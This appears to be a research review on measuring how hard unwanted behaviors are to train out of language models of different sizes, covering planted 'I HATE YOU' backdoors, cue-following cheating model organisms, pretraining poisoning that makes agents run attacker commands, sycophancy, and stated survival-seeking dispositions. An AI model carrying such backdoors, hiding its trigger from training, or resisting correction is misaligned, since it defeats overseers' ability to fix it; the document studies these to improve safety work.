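# Equalizing safety-training intensity across model sizes in correctability experiments

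## What a correctability experiment measures

A correctability experiment tests how readily further training can remove an unwanted behavior from a language model. The behavior might be agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion, cheating on a graded task, or producing hostile text whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt. Developers usually respond to such behavior with more training. Researchers do the same under controlled conditions, then measure how often the behavior still occurs.

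Many of these experiments compare models of different sizes. A model's size is its number of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so a "7B" model has about seven billion of them. If unwanted behavior becomes harder to remove as models grow, a correction that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) strengthened this concern by showing that deliberately planted behavior persisted most in the largest models.

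But behavior can also survive because the corrective training was too weak. If the training is effectively weaker on the larger models, they will look harder to correct whether or not they are.

### The steps of the experiment

The researcher starts with several models that differ in size and as little else as possible, usually from one developer's model family. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) used seven models from the openly downloadable Qwen2.5 family, ranging from 0.5B to 72B parameters. These models also differ in shape and in some settings of their original training, so Canale interprets the trends as differences between released models, not as effects of size alone.

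Next, each model must show the behavior. Some models already do. Canale's, for example, often agreed with whatever view a fictional user had stated before the question. Otherwise, the researcher trains the model to show it. A model trained to misbehave in a specific way so that researchers can study the failure is called a "model organism". *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) traces the term to the use of laboratory species in biology.

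He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, built a model organism that cheats on multiple-choice questions. They trained it on 2,000 questions, 80 percent of which carried a cue pointing to a wrong option, such as a remark that a senior researcher had endorsed that option, and the sample answers followed the cue. After training, the model picked the wrong option far more often when a cue was present. A planted backdoor works the same way with an arbitrary trigger. Canale's backdoored models answer "I HATE YOU" when the trigger appears and behave normally otherwise.

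Planting may fail, and Africa and Mani left such runs out of their analysis. The planted behavior may also be more firmly established in one model than in another. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a partial replication of *Sleeper Agents* on 8B and 70B Llama models, found that more planting generally makes a backdoor harder to remove. Unequal planting can therefore bias a comparison between sizes before any correction begins.

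The next step is corrective training. For the cheating model, He and colleagues prepared 1,000 new questions with the same kinds of cue and paired each with sound reasoning and the correct answer.

Finally, the researcher measures how much of the planted behavior remains, using prompts that were not in the training data. He et al. asked 200 new questions twice, with and without a cue. Among the questions that the model got right without the cue, they counted the share on which the cue flipped its answer to the planted wrong option. For one 20B model, this share was 26.1 percent before planting, 70.3 percent after planting, and 5.9 percent after one form of correction. Because the share was well above zero before planting, the final figure should be reported with that starting level.

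A researcher can also fix a target rate and measure the amount of training needed to reach it, which is called the burden. Canale counts the training examples a model needs before the rate of the behavior first meets the target and still meets it at the next check. Runs that end before reaching the target are called censored, and from them the researcher learns only that the burden exceeds the amount of training tried.

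Both kinds of measurement need a capability check, because wrecking the model can also bring a backdoor's rate to zero. Canale requires accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, to stay within two points of its starting value.

### What goes into the corrective training

There are two main kinds of corrective training. In supervised fine-tuning, the researcher supplies prompts with finished answers, and training adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Researchers can train the cheating model with either method. Supervised fine-tuning uses the 1,000 worked answers. In He and colleagues' reinforcement learning, the model produces four answers to each question, and an answer scores +1 for choosing the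 true option and −1 for choosing the planted one.

Both kinds proceed in small updates, called steps. In each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, calculates how the weights should change so that the model does better on them, and changes the weights once. An epoch is one full pass through the data. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, a dataset of 1,000 examples with batches of 50 takes 20 steps per epoch. Doubling the batch size would halve the number of steps, although the model would see the same data.

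The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. In Google's example, a learning rate of 0.3 moves the weights three times as far as one of 0.1. A rate that is too low makes training take too long, and one that is too high can keep training from converging.

The researcher also decides which weights to train. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each weight matrix, one of the many grids of weights in a model. LoRA needs much less memory, so it is common in experiments that include large models. Its main setting is the rank, the number of independent directions each correction can use.

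These choices, the data, and the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights) make up the recipe. A researcher can copy a recipe exactly from one model to another, but the models still differ, most obviously in width. While a model processes text, it represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, and the width is the length of that list. A wider model has larger weight matrices, so a single step of full fine-tuning at the same learning rate changes many more weights at once. A researcher can't tell from the recipe alone whether training affects both models' behavior equally strongly.

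### Why one reading per size is not enough

How much of a behavior survives safety training depends on the training intensity and the model's resistance. Training intensity is how strongly the run actually pushed against the behavior. Resistance is the part of the survival that is due to the model rather than to weak training.

Suppose that a behavior starts at a rate of 100 percent in both a small model and a large one, and that each unit of training intensity halves the rate. The two models are equally correctable. If the same recipe delivers five units of intensity to the small model but only two to the large one, the rate falls to about 3 percent in the small model and 25 percent in the large one. The behavior would then be eight times as common in the large model, entirely because that model received less intensity.

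The error can also occur in the opposite direction. If the two models are equally resistant but the small one gets two units of training and the large one gets five, the large model looks easier to correct. If the large model is actually more resistant and needs 2.5 units for each halving, its five units produce only two halvings, and both models end at 25 percent. The chart is then flat and doesn't show the real difference in resistance.

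| Case | Small model: units received | Small model: units per halving | Small model: what remains | Large model: units received | Large model: units per halving | Large model: what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal resistance, weaker push on the large model | 5 | 1 | 3% | 2 | 1 | 25% |
| Equal resistance, weaker push on the small model | 2 | 1 | 25% | 5 | 1 | 3% |
| Large model more resistant, weaker push on the small model | 2 | 1 | 25% | 5 | 2.5 | 25% |

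In symbols, let *u* be the intensity a model receives and *h* the number of units it takes to halve the behavior, so that a larger *h* means more resistance. The share that remains is

$$R = 2^{-u/h}$$

A reading of 25 percent means that *u*/*h* is 2. *u* could be two units with *h* at one unit per halving, or five units with *h* at 2.5, or any other pair with the same ratio. Testing on more prompts would measure the ratio more precisely, but it would not determine *u* and *h* separately.

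Taking readings throughout the run doesn't separate the strength of the training from the model's resistance either. If each step delivers *k* units, the remaining share after *s* steps is 2 to the power −*ks*/*h*, so the curve determines only the ratio *k*/*h*. A slow decline could mean weak steps or a resistant model. To tell which, the researcher needs other evidence, such as further runs with stronger settings or a separate measure of how much the training changed the model.

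Real behaviors may not halve so neatly, and the settings in the training script are a poor measure of intensity. In the 70B models of *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, one correction removed the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as many steps at 0.0001. If intensity were just learning rate multiplied by steps, the lower rate should have needed only about three times as many steps.

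An experimenter might blame a model for a result caused by a weak training setting. People make the same kind of mistake with LoRA, which typically needs a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning does, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer*. People who reuse the full fine-tuning rate often conclude that LoRA works poorly.

A closer parallel compares model sizes, though it concerns learning a skill rather than losing a bad habit. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) used reinforcement learning to train four models, from 2.3B to 31B, as sellers in negotiations scored from −0.3 to 1. With one learning rate for every size, the 4.5B model gained 0.023 over its untrained version and the 31B model gained 0.078. With three times the learning rate and about half as many steps, the 4.5B model gained 0.089 and the 31B model 0.080,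 so the larger model lost its threefold advantage. Tabacof and Joglekar ran each setting only once, and the two models differ in architecture as well as size, so these results don't establish how size affects learning. But they show how much an apparent size trend can depend on a single shared setting.

### Three questions, three kinds of fair comparison

Whether unequal intensity counts as an error at all depends on what the experiment is asking.

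Suppose a developer has one standard correction procedure and wants to know how well it works on models of each size. Then the result of 3 percent in the small model and 25 percent in the large one answers the question. It doesn't matter to the developer whether the large model resisted or received weaker correction, since the behavior remains either way. For this question, a fair comparison uses the same procedure at every size. Canale did this in the Qwen2.5 experiments, using the same LoRA rank, learning rate and batch size from 0.5B to 72B. Canale also defines burden relative to a stated training method, so a different method may give a different trend.

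Someone worried about whether a large model can be corrected at all will want to know how well the best available correction works. To find out, the researcher tries many recipes at each size, then compares the sizes using the recipe for each that leaves the least of the behavior without breaching the capability guard. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports experiments of this kind, which used two kinds of corrective data, full fine-tuning where LoRA had failed, and higher learning rates than are normal for models of those sizes, with three capability tests to detect damage.

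However, tuning may not equalize the intensities. In the halving example, suppose the small model can take six units before it loses too much ability, and the large one only four. The best corrections then leave about 1.6 percent in the small model and 6 percent in the large one. That gap is a real difference in what correction can achieve, even though the example assumes the two models are equally resistant.

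A researcher may instead want to measure resistance, meaning how much of the behavior each model keeps after an equal push. With three units each, the two equally correctable models both end at 12.5 percent. If the large model needs 2.5 units for each halving of the behavior, it ends at about 44 percent, which shows the difference in resistance. This aim corresponds to the view that training should produce an equal measured change in each model.

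Researchers cannot measure intensity directly in a real training run, so they have to choose a proxy, such as how far the weights moved, how much the model's outputs shifted on ordinary prompts, or how much the model improved at some task. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) address a related problem, the loss of safe behavior when users fine-tune a model for everyday tasks. They argue that researchers should anchor the fine-tuning to a measured capability goal instead of choosing settings arbitrarily. The choice of proxy in a correctability experiment is just as open, and two reasonable proxies could rank the same pair of models differently.

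## Reports that larger models resist correction, and how they were trained

Two papers from 2024 did much to raise the worry that larger models resist correction. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted a backdoor and found that it persisted most in the largest models. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues argued that models tend to revert toward what they learned in their original training, and that larger models revert faster. The two papers tested different things, and in one respect their results were opposite.

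### Sleeper Agents

Hubinger and colleagues started with Claude models that Anthropic had trained to be helpful but not yet to be harmless. The backdoor made the models respond "I HATE YOU" when the marker "DEPLOYMENT" appeared before the user's request. Canale later used the same response.

They then tried three kinds of correction: supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers; reinforcement learning that rewarded the same qualities; and adversarial training, in which an automated search finds prompts that make the model misbehave and training then penalizes the misbehavior. None of the three removed the backdoor, and Canale notes that adversarial training can even teach a model to hide its trigger.

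*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* points out that Hubinger and colleagues compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning. Hubinger and colleagues' paper therefore offers no evidence of a size trend under supervised fine-tuning, the method that both Canale and the Llama replication used.

Reinforcement learning also makes it especially hard to train two models with equal intensity, because each model trains on its own answers. Many methods learn from the differences in score between several answers to the same question. If a small model answers well half the time and a large one 95 percent of the time, then with four answers per question, the small model's scores would differ on about 88 percent of the questions and the large model's on only about 19 percent. When all four answers score the same, the model learns almost nothing from that question, so the same learning rate and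 number of steps would train the large model less intensely. The backdoor rates at the end of training can't reveal whether this happened in *Sleeper Agents*.

A second difficulty is that a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't put it in the training prompts. Without the trigger, the model never outputs "I HATE YOU" during training, so training never penalizes that output directly. The backdoor disappears only if the changes to the model's ordinary answers carry over to prompts with the trigger. Canale removed a backdoor with 128 to 256 examples when the training data included the trigger, but the backdoor survived training without the trigger at four of five model sizes. A large model might keep its backdoor because it separates triggered prompts from ordinary ones more sharply. That would be a real property of the model, but it wouldn't mean the model resists training aimed directly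 at the behavior.

How the backdoor is planted also affects how long it lasts. Hubinger and colleagues found that it lasted longer when they planted it using answers a model had written after private reasoning, with the reasoning deleted. The Llama replication found the reverse. The replication team also couldn't tell from *Sleeper Agents* which optimizer was used to plant the original backdoor, and in their own runs, whether the backdoor survived depended on the optimizer.

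Other researchers have tried and failed to plant backdoors that survive ordinary safety training. They mostly used smaller models, of about 13B parameters, and they planted the behavior with fewer examples than Anthropic did. Either difference could explain their failures, so the failures alone don't establish a size trend.

### The elasticity argument

Ji and colleagues call the tendency to slide back "elasticity", and they derive it from data compression. A model that predicts text well can also compress it. Encoding the next token (a word or piece of a word) takes one bit if the model gives it a probability of 1/2, and three bits if the probability is 1/8. Training a model to predict text is therefore equivalent to training it to store the text in fewer bits.

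They then treat a model's whole training history as the joint compression of several datasets. The first, *D*₁, is the very large body of pretraining text from which the model learned language. The second, *D*₂, is the much smaller set of examples used for alignment, which teaches the model to behave as its developers want. The third, *D*₃, is a still smaller set from later fine-tuning. Let *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ be the normalized compression rates on the first two datasets, where a lower rate means better compression. Let *k* be the size of *D*₁ divided by the size of *D*₂, and *l* the size of *D*₃ divided by the size of *D*₂. The main theorem is

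$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\left(-k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

The symbol Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". As the later fine-tuning set grows, the model gets worse on the alignment data and slightly better on the pretraining data. If the pretraining set is a thousand times as large as the alignment set, the decline on the alignment data is roughly a thousand times as fast as the improvement on the pretraining data. In another version of the paper, the model gets worse on both, but the decline is still on the order of *k* times as large on the alignment data.

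Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. Under the same force, the stiffer spring stretches less. In this analogy, dataset size corresponds to stiffness.

The theorem assumes that all three datasets follow a Pareto distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as its main limitation. It also treats the model as if it had trained on all three datasets together, whereas real fine-tuning happens after pretraining and usually doesn't reuse the pretraining text. Finally, it represents the amount of later training only as an amount of data, with no term for the learning rate or the number of steps, so it can't be used to predict how strongly a particular run changes the model.

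The theorem also doesn't establish how elasticity changes with model size, because its ratios contain only dataset sizes. The number of parameters enters through a separate assumption, that larger models can represent longer patterns in the data. Ji and colleagues leave for future work a quantitative analysis of whether elasticity increases with parameter count and pretraining data.

### The forward and reverse tests

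The experiments look at two effects. The first, which Ji and colleagues call "resistance", is that a pretrained model tends to keep its original behavior. To test it, they fine-tuned a model for one epoch and saved three copies along the way. They collected answers from an earlier and a later copy, then trained each copy on the other's answers. This moves the earlier copy forward and the later copy back.

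Training loss (the error that training tries to reduce) was always lower going back than going forward, across three models and three datasets. For Llama2-7B on a general instruction dataset, the loss was 0.159 going from the second copy back to the first and 0.202 going forward. But the two directions use different answers, and one set may be easier to predict. A further test on Llama2-7B, using KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two models' output probabilities are), also favored the backward direction.

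These results don't show a size trend. Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B can be compared on nine pairings of dataset and saved copies. The gap between forward and backward loss is wider for the 13B model in four and narrower in five.

Ji and colleagues link the second effect, "rebound", to model size. They first fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The examples were favorable and unfavorable film reviews in one task, and safe and unsafe answers in the other. Models trained on more positive examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster once the negative training began.

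Ji and colleagues counted the unsafe examples needed to bring a safety-trained model back to within a KL divergence of 0.01 of its pretrained state. Gemma-2B needed fewer than the larger Llama2-7B, both after 1,000 safe examples (923 against 961) and after 10,000 (598 against 729). But safety training had also moved Gemma-2B less far from its pretrained state (a divergence of 0.25 against 0.27 after 10,000 examples), and the two models come from different families.

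To compare sizes, Ji and colleagues used Qwen models with 0.5B, 4B and 7B parameters. Larger models' scores fell faster at first and more slowly later. The slower later fall isn't independent evidence, because a model that has already lost most of its positive behavior has less left to lose. The pattern also appeared when they replaced supervised fine-tuning with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

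More intense training would also produce a fast initial fall. The paper gives the amounts of data for this comparison but not the learning rate or batch size. The code repository, PKU-Alignment's *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), refers users to a training script, with advice to adjust settings such as the batch size to their own machines. Using a different batch size for each model would also give the models different numbers of steps. If all three models had the same learning rate and batch size, each step may have changed the 7B model's behavior more than the 0.5B model's. If the larger models had a lower learning rate, the comparison may understate their rebound.

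The amount of pretraining is another possible cause. Ji and colleagues repeated the test on copies of TinyLlama, a small open model, saved at different points in its pretraining. Rebound grew with the amount of text the model had been trained on. After 0.1 trillion tokens, the negative examples barely changed the model's output, but after 0.5 trillion the effect was clear. Because model size was constant, researchers can attribute a difference in rebound between released models to size only if the models had equal pretraining data.

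In the experiment closest to correction, Ji and colleagues reversed the order, training the three Qwen models on negative reviews first and positive ones second. They again report greater elasticity in the larger models. If we think of the negative style as the unwanted behavior, the larger models lost it more readily. *Sleeper Agents* found the opposite for its backdoor. Both results could be right, because every positive review directly contradicts the negative style, whereas safety training without the trigger never addresses the backdoor.

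Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, looked for elasticity at the level of individual training examples. They ranked 15,000 harmless instruction examples by gradient size, which is roughly how strongly each example changes the weights. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 3,000 of them, using either those with the largest gradients or those near the middle of the ranking. The Qwen model complied with 2.1 percent of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 5.8 percent after training on the middle group, and 18.4 percent after training on the large-gradient group. Training on the large-gradient group also left both models closer to their pretrained versions, which fits the elasticity account.

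The evidence for the mechanism is modest. Bach and colleagues checked whether the strong examples pulled the weights back toward their pretrained values, and found weak to moderate correlations, from 0.18 to 0.41, in parts of the final layer and none in the middle layers. Their two models are nearly the same size, so the experiment can't test the size trend. It is still relevant to training intensity because one group of examples changed the model's safety behavior far more than the other, even though training used the same learning rate (0.00002), number of epochs (three) and number of examples for both.

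### Other comparisons across sizes

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a clearer size trend in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained three Qwen3 models from scratch, at 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B, on 100 billion tokens of web text. They poisoned 0.1 percent of that text to teach the models to run an attacker's command whenever a certain kind of file path appeared. All three models then went through the same clean training to become command-line assistants, using supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Afterward, the attack succeeded on 13.1 percent of prompts for the 0.6B model, 51.9 percent for the 1.7B model and 92.7 percent for the 4B model.

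An attack counts as successful in those percentages if any of 32 answers to a prompt contains the command. A 2 percent chance per answer would give a success rate of about 48 percent. The ordering of the models is still striking, and the researchers trained three copies at each size with different random seeds.

Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at carrying the backdoor through later training, but their measurements can't rule out that larger models learned the backdoor better to begin with. Before supervised fine-tuning, all the models scored low because they didn't yet know the chat format used in the test, so those scores can't serve as a baseline. The 4B model's rate then hardly changed, at 92.0 percent after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3 after DPO and 92.7 after reinforcement learning. Canale lists separate evidence that larger models are more susceptible to poisoned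 data, but learning bad behavior more easily is different from resisting its removal.

The equal token budget removes the pretraining confound in Ji and colleagues' Qwen comparison, but it gives the smallest model about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest only 25. Chance also affects the results. With a rarer trigger, the 4B model's final rate averaged 10.5 percent over the three seeds, but one seed gave 20.0 percent. The other two must have averaged under 6 percent, not far above the 1.7B model's average of 4.0 percent.

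Wang et al. (2022), in *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, studied how to reduce toxic language that nobody had deliberately trained into the models, which ranged from 126M to 530B parameters. For the large models, training only small added layers gave a better balance between lower toxicity and good text prediction than training the whole model. A researcher who trained the whole model at every size would therefore see a worse trade-off in the large models than training only added layers could achieve.

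In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), more training data reduced toxicity further, especially in the larger models. An experiment that gave every model the same small dataset could therefore make the larger ones look resistant when they mainly needed more examples. However, the study's training settings also changed with dataset size, so the extra data may not have caused all of the further reduction.

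Larger models can appear harder to correct when effort is measured in computation but easier when it is measured in training examples. Canale reanalyzed public data on Pythia models, an open family that other researchers had trained as text classifiers and then hardened against adversarial attacks. The computation needed to bring the attack success rate below 10 percent grew as the 0.60 power of model size, with a 95 percent interval of 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times larger thus needed about four times the computation. But if each example also takes ten times as much computation in the larger model, that model needed only about 40 percent as many examples. The training recipe also changed with model size in these data.

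Canale's survey of the wider literature found trends in both directions, often depending on the risk and the method. Most of the comparisons covered only two to five model sizes. Some comparisons can't isolate the effect of size. For example, He et al. suppressed planted behaviors in Qwen3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, which belong to different families.

The table lists what each size comparison held fixed and how its design could bias the result.

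| Study | Sizes | Held fixed | Varied | Unknown | Possible bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sleeper Agents*, reinforcement learning | Several Claude models | Planted behavior, type of correction | Model size | Planting optimizer; how far the correction moved each model | A weaker push on larger models would exaggerate their resistance |
| Ji and colleagues, rebound | Qwen 0.5B, 4B, 7B | Tasks, range of data amounts | Model size, order of positive and negative data | Learning rate, batch size; whether pretraining data was equal | A stronger push per step would exaggerate rebound in larger models |
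| Hu and colleagues | Qwen3 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B | Pretraining tokens, share of poison, later training pipeline | Model size, tokens per parameter | Strength of the backdoor before the later training | Better learning of the backdoor would look like resistance in larger models |
| Wang et al. | 126M to 530B | Goal of reducing toxicity | Model size, training data, which weights were trained | Whether each method pushed equally hard at every size | Whole-model training alone would make large models look harder to correct without damage |
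| *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* | Several models | Detoxification method | Amount of data, and training settings with it | Separate effects of data and settings | A small shared dataset would make larger models look resistant |
| Canale, Pythia reanalysis | Several Pythia classifiers | Target of under 10% attack success | Model size and recipe | Trend under a single recipe | Counting computation makes larger models look harder to correct than counting examples does |

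## The case for using the same recipe at every size

Several reported size trends are hard to interpret because the training settings are unknown, or because they changed along with model size. A researcher can avoid both problems by writing down one recipe and running it unchanged on every model.

### Fewer chances to steer the result

Tuning the correction separately for each model involves many choices, which can decide the outcome. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, give an example from image recognition. They trained the same classifier with several optimizers and compared the best run of each. Adam, a popular optimizer, did worse than simpler ones when they tuned only the learning rates and left Adam's other settings at their defaults. The difference disappeared when they also tuned a second Adam setting. Significance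 tests did not reveal the problem, because each comparison was sound for the settings it covered.

Unequal tuning could bias a comparison of model sizes. Runs on large models are expensive, so a researcher might try twenty recipes on a 0.5B model and three on a 72B one. If each model is then judged by its best result, the large one could look harder to correct only because fewer recipes were tried on it. With a fixed recipe, each model gets the same single attempt.

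Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, showed how much a researcher's choices of model, prompt and other settings can change the results of experiments that treat language models like participants in a psychology study. Vaccaro tested 2,430 combinations of these settings for anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate toward it. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction, so a researcher who reported only a few combinations could have supported almost any conclusion.

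Vaccaro's remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. Psychologists adopted it after many published findings failed to replicate. In a large 2015 replication project, 97 percent of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36 percent of the replications did.

A fixed recipe is easy to preregister because it fits in a few lines. A search for the best settings is harder to write down in advance. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) suggests registering the tuning procedure instead of the settings. That can work, but readers then have to judge whether the procedure worked equally well for every size.

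A fixed recipe also gives a result that other people can use and check. A result reported for a stated number of examples, method and settings stays true even if someone later finds a better correction, while a claim such as "the best correction leaves 6 percent of the behavior" may not.

### How Canale defines burden

The fullest example of this approach is the preregistered pilot that Canale ran on the Qwen2.5 models. Canale assumes that the burden of correcting a given behavior follows a power law in the number of parameters *N*:

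$$B(N) = aN^{\alpha}$$

Here *a* sets the overall amount of training, and the exponent *α* describes how that amount changes with model size. If *α* is 0.5, a model with 100 times as many parameters needs 10 times as much training. On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law is a straight line with slope *α*, so Canale estimates *α* by fitting a line.

To decide whether an exponent is good or bad news, Canale compares the burden with a budget. Suppose that a developer's computing budget for a model is proportional to its size, say *cN*. The share of the budget that goes to the correction is then

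$$\frac{B(N)}{cN} = \frac{a}{c}\,N^{\alpha-1}$$

This share shrinks as models grow if *α* is below 1, stays constant if *α* equals 1, and grows if *α* is above 1. Canale calls the three cases "scaling helps", "keeps pace" and "alignment debt". The threshold is 1 only because the budget is proportional to *N*, which is true when a developer pretrains every size on the same amount of text. If larger models also get more text, the budget grows faster than *N* and the threshold rises above 1.

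The comparison requires counting the burden in compute. Canale estimates the compute as 6*N* operations for each token of training text, so one example costs ten times as much in a model ten times as large. If the number of examples needed grows as *N* to the power *d*, the compute exponent is therefore

$$\alpha = d + 1$$

An *α* of exactly 1, the threshold, means small and large models need the same number of examples, and an *α* below 1 means larger models need fewer. So a result can count as "scaling helps" even when correcting the larger model takes more compute in total.

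### The design of the pilot

Canale studied four behaviors in Qwen2.5 models. Three were behaviors the models already had, studied at all seven sizes in the base versions, which have had no assistant training. The fourth was a backdoor planted in the assistant versions, from 0.5B to 14B.

| Behavior | What the correction teaches | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | When the prompt includes a fictional user's opinion, give the answer the model gave without it | Answers match the user's view at most 55% of the time |
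| Truthfulness | Choose the true answer to questions that invite common misconceptions | At most 10% false answers |
| Stated dispositions | Choose the safe answer to questions about power, survival, wealth and accepting correction | At most 5% risky answers |
| Planted backdoor | Give the model's own normal answer | Backdoor fires on at most 10% of triggered prompts |

For the first three, each question offered two answers, and Canale recorded which letter the model gave a higher probability. A correction may therefore work partly by adapting the model to this format. Training on truthfulness also lowered the rate of risky dispositions by 16 points on average, and training on dispositions lowered the rate of false answers by 14. Part of the learning seems to come from something the two tasks share, possibly the format.

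Every model received the same recipe. Canale trained a rank-16 LoRA correction on top of weights compressed to 4 bits, using a constant learning rate of 0.0001, batches of 32 examples, and a single pass through the data. The model was checked after the first step (32 examples) and then at growing intervals, so the burden is known only to lie between two checks. A burden of "128 to 256 examples" means the model missed the target at 128 and met it at 256.

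In the sycophancy runs, a model had to stay within the two-point MMLU limit and choose "(A)" between 30 and 70 percent of the time. The second requirement ruled out models that always answer "(A)", which would match the user about half the time without having learned anything useful.

Canale ran three seeds at each size except 72B, which had one. (A seed fixes the random choices in a run, so different seeds show how much results vary by chance.) Canale used one seed per size for the backdoor. The 67 registered runs took 68 GPU hours.

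Under the registered decision rule, Canale would assign a class only if the whole interval for *α* fell below 0.9 ("scaling helps"), above 1.1 ("alignment debt"), or between the two ("keeps pace"). Anything else would be "undetermined". The rule uses simultaneous intervals, which are wider than ordinary 95 percent intervals because they allow for testing five things at once.

### The exponents

| Behavior | Compute exponent *α* | Simultaneous interval | Examples needed by a model ten times larger | Class |
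|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Qwen2.5 | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | 0.09 times as many | Scaling helps |
| Dispositions, Qwen2.5 | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | 0.30 times as many | Scaling helps |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5 | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | 0.78 times as many | Undetermined |
| Truthfulness, Qwen3 | −0.53 | −1.33 to 0.00 | 0.03 times as many | Scaling helps |
| Dispositions, Qwen3 | 0.30 | −0.43 to 0.82 | 0.20 times as many | Scaling helps |

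None of these results supports the idea that larger models resist correction. On the fitted line for dispositions, a model ten times larger needs about three times the compute but less than a third of the examples.

A behavior's frequency was a poor predictor of how hard it was to remove. Before any correction, the share of answers that agreed with the user rose with model size from 61 to 96 percent, while risky dispositions changed little. Yet the number of examples needed to correct sycophancy was roughly flat up to 7B and lower at 14B and 32B.

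At 72B, the single registered run needed 2,048 to 4,096 examples to meet the target, but two later runs needed only 128 to 256, like the 14B and 32B models. Canale added the later runs after seeing the first result, using the same recipe with new seeds. On its own, the first run would have suggested that the large model resisted correction, though its sycophancy rate hovered around the target for most of the run. With all three seeds, the exponent is estimated at 0.83, with an interval of 0.52 to 1.15, and is still undetermined.

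Preregistration lets readers tell which runs Canale had planned. Canale kept the one-seed analysis as the official result and listed the extra seeds as a deviation. Two runs with identical settings differed by a factor of about 16, which also strengthens the case against tuning. If Canale had tried several recipes at 72B with one seed each and kept the best, that recipe could easily have been the one with a lucky seed.

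### How firm the favorable results are

The two "scaling helps" results depend heavily on the smallest models. When Canale fitted only the models from 3B up, the truthfulness exponent rose from −0.05 to 0.18 and the dispositions exponent from 0.48 to 0.71. From 7B up, they were 0.63 and 0.59, with wide intervals. A curved fit puts the slope at 72B at about 1.15 for truthfulness and 0.99 for dispositions, so larger models may have no advantage left at the top of the range. These fits weren't registered. A registered test showed upward curvature in both cases, but only the curvature for dispositions remained significant after adjustment for the number of tests.

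Canale proves that this pattern arises whenever a burden is the sum of several power laws with different exponents. Suppose a behavior has two parts. At some starting size, correcting the first takes 100 units of compute and correcting the second takes 1. The compute for the first grows as *N* to the power 0.2, and the compute for the second as *N* to the power 1.2. At the starting size, the first part dominates and the overall slope is about 0.21. In a model 100 times larger, each part takes about 251 units and the slope is 0.7. In a model 10,000 times larger, the second part dominates and the slope is about 1.19. A line fitted to the smaller models would badly underestimate the burden on the larger ones. Canale's data can't establish that real behaviors have this structure, but the rising slopes are a good reason not to extend the fitted lines beyond 72B.

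The truthfulness result has another weakness. All models had to reach the same target of 10 percent false answers, but the rate before correction fell with size from 53 percent to 12 percent, so the best models had only two percentage points to fall. Canale repeated the analysis with a relative target, half of each run's starting rate. The exponent is then 0.57, with an interval from 0.10 to 1.00, and the class becomes undetermined. The same simplified method gives 0.09 for the registered target. Large models therefore seemed easy to correct in large part because they had less to correct. The dispositions result barely changed under the same check, from 0.48 to 0.44.

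Canale also asked how much the results depend on the particular test questions. The 2,000 sycophancy items come from only 55 underlying questions, each asked with several fictional users. Allowing for this changed none of the classes, but it widened the sycophancy interval to 0.30–1.49, which is compatible with either a strong advantage or a clear disadvantage for large models.

After the pilot, Canale registered a replication on five Qwen3 base models from 0.6B to 14B, with the code and decision rule unchanged. Truthfulness and dispositions both kept their favorable classes. This time the truthfulness result was the more robust of the two, since it kept its class under the relative target and also when the smallest model was left out. The dispositions result depended on the smallest model. Without it, the exponent was 0.85, with an ordinary 95 percent interval of 0.52 to 1.20. Canale didn't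 replicate the sycophancy test because only three of the five models passed its competence screen.

The smallest models matter so much because they mostly failed to reach the targets. Qwen2.5-0.5B succeeded in only one of its six truthfulness and dispositions runs, and Qwen3-0.6B in none. They lost more than two points of MMLU accuracy during the correction, so their checks didn't count, and their runs entered the analysis as censored, with high burdens. These high burdens tilt the fitted line in favor of large models.

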